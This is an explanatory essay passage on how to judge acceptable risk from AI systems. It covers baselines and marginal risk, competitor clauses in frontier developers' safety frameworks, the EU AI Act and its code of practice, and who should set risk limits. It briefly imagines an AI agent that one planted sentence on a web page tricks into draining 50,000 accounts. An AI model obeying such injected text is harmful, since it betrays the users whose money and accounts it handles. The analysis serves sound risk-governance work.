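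One reply is to ignore dangers that are very improbable or supported by too little evidence. This works when only one option could credibly lead to disaster, but in the vaccine example both could. Ignoring risks below a set probability also once again requires a reliable estimate of how probable each risk is.

The philosopher Martin Peterson objected more formally in 2006 that the principle is incoherent because it conflicts with other reasonable conditions on decisions. One of these is that a lower chance of disaster can always be exactly offset by worse prospects in other respects. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* replies that this condition is doubtful when the outcomes are incommensurable, and that Peterson's version of the principle is inadequate. If that is right, the principle can be coherent, but a regulator would need more than its coherence to decide whether to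 release the vaccine model.

Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, would restrict the principle to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, where some outcomes are unacceptable, and where they care little about what they could gain beyond the safest option's guaranteed minimum. AI often fails the last condition because people hope it will cure diseases and make them much richer. A company that wants to release a slightly more entertaining chatbot has a weaker claim to an exception than one with a promising cancer treatment.

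The principle is most useful when it leads people to look for more options. The vaccine model's developer could give access only to laboratories vetted by a health authority. This would preserve most of the benefit and keep the model from most terrorists. A regulator could prefer it to an open release without knowing whether the risk of a pandemic was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

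## Systems with no earlier technology to compare

Many AI products lack a baseline, meaning an existing system to compare them with under GAMAB. Sometimes the function is new. Sometimes people did the job on a much smaller scale, so their record doesn't show what happens when one system does it for millions. And sometimes the old system worked under different conditions, with protections that the new one lacks.

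### A tutor, an agent and a companion

An AI tutor comes closest to having a baseline, because human tutors teach the same subjects. A school could give both the same 1,000 questions and count the wrong explanations from each. But a human tutor might see a child for an hour a week with a parent in the next room, whereas a child can talk to an AI tutor alone at midnight. The record of human tutors is a poor guide to what could go wrong in those conversations.

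Most children have also never had a tutor. Suppose an AI tutor explains things wrongly 3% of the time and a good human tutor 1%, while a pupil with only a textbook misunderstands 10% of the material. The AI tutor would fail a comparison with the human tutor but pass one with the textbook. The right comparison depends on what the child would otherwise have had.

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as booking travel or paying bills. Human assistants have done these jobs, but never on this scale. Suppose assistants send 1 payment in 10,000 to the wrong account and the agent sends 1 in 20,000. The agent passes a comparison based on ordinary mistakes. But an attacker who finds a sentence that tricks the agent can put it on a popular web page and trick every copy that reads it, perhaps emptying 50,000 accounts in an afternoon. The human record contains no such event because nobody can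 trick 50,000 human assistants with one sentence.

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner, and its function is largely new. Friends, diaries and telephone helplines are all poor comparisons, because a friend can visit or call an ambulance, a diary doesn't reply, and a helpline has trained staff. A provider that can choose among them will tend to pick the one that makes its product look safest.

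The same product may have a good baseline for one harm and none for another. A messaging app is a fair comparator for a chatbot's leaks of private conversations, but it doesn't help predict whether people will become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Providers should therefore look for a baseline for each hazard and use GAMAB where they find one.

### Four substitute baselines

Developers of frontier models face this problem with almost every release. They often report marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with an AI system and the risk in a chosen baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, and describes four baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

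The choice can decide the result. Suppose a company asks groups of students to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. With the company's new model, 30% of the groups succeed.

| Help available to the comparison group | Groups that succeed | Marginal effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and textbooks, as before such models | 10% | +20 percentage points |
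| The company's previous model | 25% | +5 percentage points |
| A competitor's model | 30% | None |
| A human expert | 60% | −30 percentage points |

Comparing a model with **human performance** shows whether it could replace a person. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, uses this comparison in a threshold for AI research. One way for Anthropic's models to cross it is to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The comparison suits that purpose but can mislead as a test of safety. Few experts could help build a biological weapon, and nearly all of them would refuse, so a model half as good as an expert could still be dangerous if anyone can consult it at any hour.

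Often nobody knows how well people did the job before an AI system took it over. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluators may lack the correct answers needed to score either the system or the process it replaces, especially when people have long assumed that the old process is safe. It proposes comparing the two without those answers. A university could, for instance, submit the same applications twice to both its staff and its software, and compare how often each gives conflicting decisions. But consistency is only partial evidence of accuracy, since software can make the same mistake every time.

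**The world before such models** is a fixed baseline. Anthropic uses it in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would have to recruit if, for example, it had only the best AI models of 2023.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to estimate such a baseline. Analysts describe a scenario, such as a cyber attack, and estimate each number in it as if language models did not exist. They rely on historical rates, past incidents and specialists' judgement. They can then work out how much risk language models add.

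This baseline becomes more hypothetical every year. Testers will find it harder to recruit people who have learned nothing from AI, and records of crimes committed without it will go out of date. The baseline also fails for loss of control, according to the same methodology. Without an AI system, nobody can lose control of one, so AI adds the entire risk and GAMAB would permit none of it.

**The company's previous model** is the easiest comparator to test because the company can run both models through the same experiments. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its predecessor. This kind of test shows what the upgrade changed, but it cannot show that the predecessor was safe.

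Comparing a system with **a competitor's model** shows how much difference its release makes to someone who can already use the rival product. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found signs of this comparison in the safety frameworks of at least six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

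The baseline can determine which dangers a company examines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks where a new model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If those tools include last year's models, a company could stop examining a dangerous ability because it has become common.

### How small increases add up

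If a regulator lets each new model be up to 10% riskier than the last, perhaps because tests cannot reliably detect a smaller difference, the risk after *n* releases can reach 1.1ⁿ times its original level. It can nearly double in seven releases (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) and grow more than tenfold in 25, even though every release passed.

Medical statisticians call a similar effect "biocreep". If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before, a series of approvals can end with a drug that works no better than a placebo.

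*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to identify, at a minimum, any "substantial" increase in marginal risk, which it defines as one large enough to detect. This is a demanding standard for a single release, but undetectable increases can accumulate if the baseline for comparison keeps changing. The paper warns of a slippery slope and advises against comparing a new model with every model available, because some widely used ones already lack adequate safeguards.

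*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes too high.

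The simplest solution is to compare every release with the same model. If each release has to stay within 10% of the first model's risk, a second 10% increase fails because it brings the total increase to 21%. The company can still test against its latest model to find out what an upgrade changed.

As with cheap driverless taxis, growing use can raise the total harm even as each release becomes safer. Suppose a companion chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and people have 100 million conversations with it a year. That makes 1,000 harmful conversations a year. If the next version halves the rate to 1 in 200,000 but use grows tenfold to a billion conversations a year, the total rises fivefold to 5,000.

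Whether this is a deterioration depends on what people would otherwise have done. If they would have had the extra 900 million conversations with a chatbot as harmful as the old version, the total would have been 10,000, and the new version has halved it. If they would have been sleeping or talking to friends, most of the harm is new. STRMTG's rule against taking credit for avoided car injuries makes sense for chatbots too, because a provider can rarely show what its users would have done instead.

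### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some companies' frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows this only if the company rigorously confirms that the rival has done so, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 lets the company adjust its recommended security if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

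Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies release models that each make the same attack possible, both pass under a literal reading because neither is essential.

Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some countries would still hold all five owners liable.

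The same problem arises with probabilities. In an example from a discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With only two of the developers it would be 96%, so each developer can say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

The argument for these clauses is that an expensive safeguard achieves little if a criminal can simply use another model. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The company also has to judge its rivals' capabilities and safeguards correctly. Rivals keep some of this information secret, and the company saves money if it underrates their safeguards.

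The argument mostly fails for accidents. If one chatbot encourages suicidal users, removing another chatbot's protections endangers its users as well. A clause tied to the weakest competitor also lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a competitor clause that is no longer in the version in force since July 2026, but competition now affects the structure of the whole policy. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

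The policy restricts how the company may use this argument. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its risk report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

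Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on how it compares with its competitors. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building AI that can automate AI research, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead.

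The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Williams and several of her co-authors work, had mixed views on the 2026 rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre prefers honesty about constraints to commitments Anthropic would not follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The argument about competition may give a company a good reason to continue, but it does not make the risk acceptable. A risk that is too high for one company to impose is still too high when five companies impose it together. Anthropic partly concedes this by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small.

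### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, contains a rule close to GAMAB. The final text of its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets a developer skip some steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

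- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office must have received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

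The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for it to cause large-scale harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

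Developers have to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluation, and its developer does not have to publish a summary of its risk report. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the company can show that the largest, Claude Opus, is safe, and it gives the smaller Claude Sonnet similar safeguards, it can rely on the Opus result for Sonnet.

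The provision is stricter than GAMAB in some ways. The developer makes the comparison separately for each large-scale risk, so it cannot offset a greater danger from biological weapons with a smaller one from cyber attacks. A model that went through only part of the full assessment does not appear to qualify as a reference for the next model, which limits how far small increases in risk can add up. Using a rival's model as the reference is also difficult. The code assumes that developers know enough about their own models, but it assumes this for other models only if they have all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training).

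The code's rule on reference models is weakest in its treatment of older models. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without completing the code's assessment, if there are no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. EU railway law is more cautious because a reference system must be one that would still qualify for approval today.

The conditions also do not include how many people will use the new model. But the code lists the number of users as a source of risk, and its recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, call for developers to consider adoption trends when they identify risks. A developer that expects ten times as many users therefore has a reason to doubt that the new model is similarly safe, regardless of its benchmark scores.

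The provision is of little use for a new kind of system. The first companion chatbot or the first model with a dangerous new ability has no reference model, so its developer must do the full assessment.

### Limits that need no predecessor

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) and the tolerability bands can be applied without an earlier system for comparison, but providers usually have no data before launch to show that a new product meets their limits.

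Without a baseline, it can be hard to tell how much harm a system causes even after launch. Suppose 10 million people use a companion chatbot. MEM would allow it to cause 100 deaths a year. At a rate close to the worldwide average, about 1,000 of these people would die by suicide each year without the chatbot. If 1,100 die, the chatbot might appear to have caused all 100 deaths that MEM allows. But lonely people may be more likely both to use a companion chatbot and to die by suicide, so as many as 2,000 could have died without it. In that case, the chatbot would have prevented 900 deaths, and the provider cannot tell which estimate is right.

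The duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonable (ALARP) is more practical, because a provider can always compare its product with and without a safeguard. Suppose an AI tutor gives 50 million explanations a year, and a checking program would reduce the error rate from 3% to 2%. The program would cost €300,000 a year and prevent 500,000 wrong explanations, or €0.60 for each error prevented. The provider can decide whether that is worth paying without knowing how often human tutors are wrong.

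This works for choosing safeguards but not for deciding whether the product should exist. A companion chatbot might still be intolerable after its provider has added every reasonable protection. HSE also expects most ALARP decisions to start from established good practice, and a new kind of product has none.

### Building a baseline through staged release

A provider can collect the missing evidence by releasing a product to a small group first and expanding in steps. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in steps in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and ending with the largest in November.

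A larger expansion puts more people at risk of harms that the previous stage was too small to reveal. If none of *n* users suffers a particular harm, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, the same formula that Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars. After 1,000 users without harm, the rate could still be 3 in 1,000. If the provider then expands to 10,000 users, that rate would harm 30 people on average. Expanding to 2,000 would reduce this number to six, but the provider would need many more stages to reach the public.

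The companion chatbot's provider needs to know how many harms would have happened without it, as well as how many happen among its users. It could create a comparison group by giving a randomly chosen half of applicants access at once and the other half access six months later. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, and 50 of those who wait need hospital treatment for self-harm. If 75 users need it, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But an increase of a tenth, from 50 to 55, could easily be due to chance. The provider would need about 160,000 people in each group to have even a 50% chance of detecting an increase that small.

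One objection to staged release is that it exposes people to danger in order to learn about it. Medical researchers do the same, but they must obtain consent, submit their plans to an ethics committee, and stop if patients do badly. A provider could adopt these rules and compensate anyone its product harms. It could also reply that companies launching to everyone at once expose far more people and learn less, because they have no comparison group.

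This reply is reasonable for adults who volunteer to try a companion chatbot. It is weaker for a school that gives every pupil an AI tutor, because children cannot give full consent and may be unable to refuse. It is weaker still for an agent that sends emails or payments to people who never agreed to take part.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Enthusiastic adults could use a chatbot for months without trouble, while isolated teenagers become dependent on it. A provider therefore has to include vulnerable people at some stage of testing, with closer supervision, or keep the product from them. A six-month trial will also miss dependence that takes three years to develop, however many people take part.

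Staged release also only measures the rate of harm. If the first version of a chatbot harms 1 user in 1,000, the provider has a baseline for the second version, but nobody has yet decided that 1 in 1,000 is acceptable. Using that figure in GAMAB without such a decision would let the first provider set the standard.

A small first stage may offer no protection against a catastrophe, because a single user with a sufficiently dangerous model could cause one. Expanding in steps also helps only if the provider can withdraw the product when something goes wrong. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for download cannot do that, because it cannot recall the copies.

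## Who decides what is acceptable

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 9(5) requires that this risk "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall. It does not specify who makes that judgment, but Article 16 makes the provider responsible for compliance. The provider of the admissions tool can also certify its own compliance, so no outside body has to agree with its judgment before the tool goes on sale.

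The Act sets no numerical limit either. According to the European Commission, Article 9 requires providers to test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. The provider therefore chooses the limit, runs the tests and judges the result.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The European Parliament wanted a more flexible test (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, 2023). The final law combines elements of both.

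| | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on residual risk | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged to be acceptable | Judged to be acceptable |
| Reduction through design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible, with experts and outside stakeholders where relevant | As far as technically feasible |
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
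| System's benefits | Not mentioned | Weighed against risk measures | Not mentioned |

Parliament got "technically feasible" into the law, but not the word "reasonably" in the verdict, the weighing of benefits or the role for outsiders.

The Council, which represents national governments, added another limit, so Article 9 now covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, the article does not require anyone to judge a risk that the provider cannot reasonably reduce, even though such a risk may be the best reason not to sell the system.

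These rules were due to apply to the admissions tool from August 2026, but legislators have postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. One reason was that technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025).

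### The case for reasonableness

Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised "as far as possible" because a provider can always add another safeguard, so the phrase sets no limit. Makers of medical devices had already faced this problem. Their international risk standard once treated the EU's "as far as possible" much like ALARP, which let them consider costs. The Commission objected in 2010, and the revised standard excluded "economic considerations". An industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

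Manufacturers now usually meet the requirement by showing that their safeguards are state of the art. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected AI providers to do the same, but objected that "state of the art" may mean little more than what large technology companies already do. They cite Google, which announced in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, so as to keep up with OpenAI. If a whole industry lowers its standards to compete, a test based on industry practice becomes weaker.

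They preferred the approach that courts take in negligence cases. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm was, what a precaution would have cost, and how much it would have made the activity less useful. For example, lowering the power of an electric surgical instrument could make it safer, but the surgeon might then be unable to operate with it. Reasonableness can also require a provider not to sell a system, if the risk is still too high for the benefit after the provider has done everything it can. They suggested ALARP as a compromise between the Commission and Parliament, because it allows for costs but still favours safety.

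The main objection is that reasonableness lets providers weigh people's rights against the cost of protecting them. A provider could leave a discriminatory fault in its software because the repair costs too much. Prinzie's point that benefits typically cannot compensate for infringing a right applies to any such calculation. Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves acknowledge that technologists are poorly placed to make these value judgements, and that companies gain by resolving doubts in favour of lower costs.

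One argument against a strict rule is that it leaves the same judgements in place and makes them harder to see. A manufacturer that records costs in a separate document still decides how much safety is worth paying for. If the provider has to show its calculation, an inspector can dispute the figures.

This answer depends on who can see the provider's calculation. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, but not to publish it. A rejected applicant would not learn what value the provider had put on her university place, so she could not argue that it was too low. The provider's judgment of what is reasonable is therefore easier to defend when someone else has already set the prohibitions and the limits for each group, and the provider weighs costs only within them.

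### How strict is the final wording?

Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 9 lets a provider consider costs. Suppose the provider of the admissions tool values each wrongful rejection at €30,000, the earlier estimate of lost earnings. Retraining the tool on more vocational certificates would prevent 20 wrongful rejections a year and cost €900,000 a year, or €45,000 per rejection prevented. Building a separate model for rare certificates would prevent another 20 a year and cost €6 million a year, or €300,000 per rejection prevented.

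| Reading of Article 9 | Retraining (€45,000 each) | Separate model (€300,000 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything technically feasible | Required | Required |
| ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 | Required | Not required |
| Ordinary cost-benefit test | Not required | Not required |

Supporters of an ordinary cost-benefit test point out that legislators dropped "as far as possible" and that the Act also aims to support innovation. But legislators also left out Parliament's "reasonably", so the drafting history does not clearly support either side.

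ALARP fits the article's wording best because it gives some weight to both "as far as technically feasible" and the requirement that measures be "appropriate". A pure cost-benefit test gives the first phrase almost no effect, while the strictest reading ignores the second. Courts may read the article differently once it applies.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a system's benefits can justify a higher residual risk. The German law professor Martin Ebers argues that the Act does not provide for weighing risks against benefits, but EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits to patients. If Ebers is right, software that helps diagnose cancer is allowed no more residual risk than software that allocates staff bonuses. Other lawyers reply that "acceptable" in the Act is broad enough to take benefits into account.

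Courts will usually examine a provider's decision about acceptable risk after something has gone wrong, when people tend to overestimate how predictable the harm was. One proposed solution comes from company law, where judges in many countries avoid second-guessing business decisions that directors made carefully and in good faith. A court would examine how the provider reached its decision and would not penalise it merely because harm followed. This would protect careful providers from being judged in hindsight, but it would also leave them to decide how much harm other people should bear.

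### What the European standard asks for

The Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that a European standards body wrote at the Commission's request and the EU listed in its Official Journal. EN 18228 is the standard meant to cover Article 9. The current draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for risk acceptability, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk. The provider may not put the system on the market if the overall risk is unacceptable, according to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) from the German engineering association VDE.

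The draft defines an acceptable risk as one that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". In practice, the provider has to work out what those values are. The draft describes consulting affected people as useful when defining criteria, and lets organisations such as charities represent them. But it defines consultation only as seeking views before a decision, so a provider could listen to applicants with vocational certificates and then choose the limit it had already planned.

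The draft goes further on rights than most safety standards. It counts any interference with a fundamental right as a harm, even if the person loses nothing and never finds out. A patient whose medical records leak without her knowledge has suffered harm under EN 18228, although she would score zero in a calculation of lost healthy years. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows people to limit under certain conditions. This distinction helps a provider identify which interferences it can never justify, but it does not establish how often the provider may risk the others.

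When Prinzie asked the standards forum how to set such limits, the only reply recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives and involving the people affected, but gave no method. The 2026 draft has an annex on acceptance criteria for interferences with rights. The annex is informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

The standards committee finished an earlier draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The formal consultation began on 7 May 2026, and the standards distributor iTeh lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date in *AI Risk Management*. In Germany, the public could comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

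Those comments may come too late for the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards that lets them skip the final vote if the consultation is positive and leave the comments for the next version. This should give providers a standard sooner, but any faults in how it treats rights could remain until it is revised.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, points out that the bodies developing EU standards for AI have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical ones. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to ensure that they work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). But even a fully open process would leave the provider to set the limit, because the draft does not contain one.

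### Who sets the limits in other industries

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe set the limits themselves. Their best-known figure, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, comes from a short calculation:

1. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours.
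3. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each cause such an accident, and divided the rate equally among them.

The number 100 was a convenient assumption, so the limit is less scientific than it looks. But the limit is public, and every manufacturer has to meet it. Regulators also limit less severe failures. Those that might injure passengers without killing anyone should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.

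Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, publishes numerical targets, and operators have to make the case that their plants are safe. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, ONR's upper level is one accident in 100,000 years and its objective is one in 10 million years. ONR's inspectors assess the operator's case, whereas the provider of the admissions tool assesses itself.

Norway gives offshore oil companies more freedom. They set their own acceptance criteria for major accidents and acute pollution, and a regulator supervises them. But the authorities require that no fire, explosion or other accidental load with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 or more disable a platform's main safety functions, such as its escape routes.

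In 2012, Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger argued that the authorities should set the acceptance criteria. A company chooses the level of safety that suits its own finances, but a major accident also harms people outside the company, so society would want a stricter limit.

Suppose a blowout would cost an oil company €1 billion and fishermen and coastal towns another €2 billion. A new valve would cost €2 million a year and lower the yearly probability of a blowout by 1 in 1,000. It would save the company €1 million a year on average, so the company would not buy it. The valve would save society as a whole €3 million a year, so an authority would require it.

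Making the company pay for all the damage would also correct this, but only if the company can afford to pay and the victims can prove their losses. A catastrophe could cost more than any AI company owns, and a wrongly rejected applicant may never discover the error.

Defenders of the Norwegian approach can reply that regulators know less than operators about each platform. An old platform may be unable to meet a limit that a new one meets easily, and a company that only follows official numbers may stop looking for dangers they don't cover.

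This is a good reason to let operators choose their safety measures, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much oil may reach other people's beaches. A regulator needs some technical knowledge of what is achievable, and at what cost, to set that limit, but it can require companies to supply the data. Norway's rules partly follow this division, because the authorities fixed the 1 in 10,000 limit and left companies to design platforms that meet it.

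AI companies also know more than regulators about their systems, but often not enough to estimate the risk. Letting them set the limit on acceptable risk is therefore less useful than it is in the offshore industry, where engineers have decades of accident records.

### Acceptance criteria for frontier models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets the companies that sign it set their own criteria for acceptable risk. For each large-scale risk, a company defines measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may use other criteria instead of tiers for some risks, but not for the four the code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks;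 and harmful manipulation.

The company also has to include a safety margin. The margin should allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that people bypass.

Suppose a company decides that a model reaches a dangerous tier if it enables 30% of novices to complete a certain laboratory task. In the company's test, 22% succeed. In the past, users have raised such results by up to 10 percentage points by finding better ways to prompt the company's models. With a margin of 10 points, the company has to assume that 32% could succeed and treat the model as having reached the tier. With a margin of 5 points, the model would stay below it. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size.

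A margin also cannot correct a tier set at the wrong level. If a success rate of 15% would already make attacks much more likely, the company would be measuring its margin from a tier that is too high.

If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it before going ahead. The EU's AI Office receives the company's safety framework and its reports on each model, and can question both. The European Parliament notes that signing the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. The AI Office therefore has some power to reject a weak criterion, but it depends on the company for much of the evidence.

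The code also divides responsibility within the company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published for the Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Separating these roles makes it harder for one executive to approve a model that everyone else considers dangerous. But it does little to address Abrahamsen and Aven's objection, because people whose company profits from the release may hold all four.

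### Public and multi-stakeholder panels

At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI companies agreed to define intolerable risks with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want affected groups to contribute to judgements about acceptable risk, and a regulator with political legitimacy to issue guidance. They warn that inviting charities and campaigners to standards meetings is not enough, because many lack the money, eligibility or influence to take part effectively.

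The EU already has an advisory forum for the AI Act. In November 2026, its members elected one co-chair to represent non-commercial views and another to represent commercial ones, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The forum could recommend limits but cannot impose them.

Members of the public seem able to distinguish between uses of AI that a single rule would treat alike. In 2019, researchers in England convened two citizens' juries, each with 18 people meeting for five days. The jurors considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if this made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but considered explanations at least as important for recruitment and criminal justice. However, there were only 36 jurors, and the researchers did not ask how many errors they would tolerate.

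Panels may be worse at choosing numbers. In 2000, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman published a study of about 500 mock juries that decided how much companies should pay as punishment. After discussion, juries typically awarded more than their median member had proposed beforehand. A panel asked to set an acceptable yearly probability of catastrophe might likewise choose a figure that depended more on the discussion than on its members' values.

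The format of the discussion seems to matter. Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, in which people receive balanced information and talk in small, moderated groups. They found little sign that groups routinely moved towards extremes or that privileged members dominated.

A regulator could ask a panel to choose between outcomes rather than name a limit. For example, one version of an admissions tool might wrongly reject 100 people a year, 60 of them from the 2,000 applicants with vocational certificates. Another might wrongly reject 130, spread evenly across applicants, so that 13 have these certificates. If the panel prefers the second version and explains that no group should bear most of the errors, the regulator can use that reason to set a limit on wrongful rejections for each group.

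The people most at risk could still be outvoted. If a tenth of the public has vocational certificates, a randomly chosen jury of 18 will include about two people who do. The regulator would have to reserve more seats for them and rule out unlawful discrimination before the jury meets.
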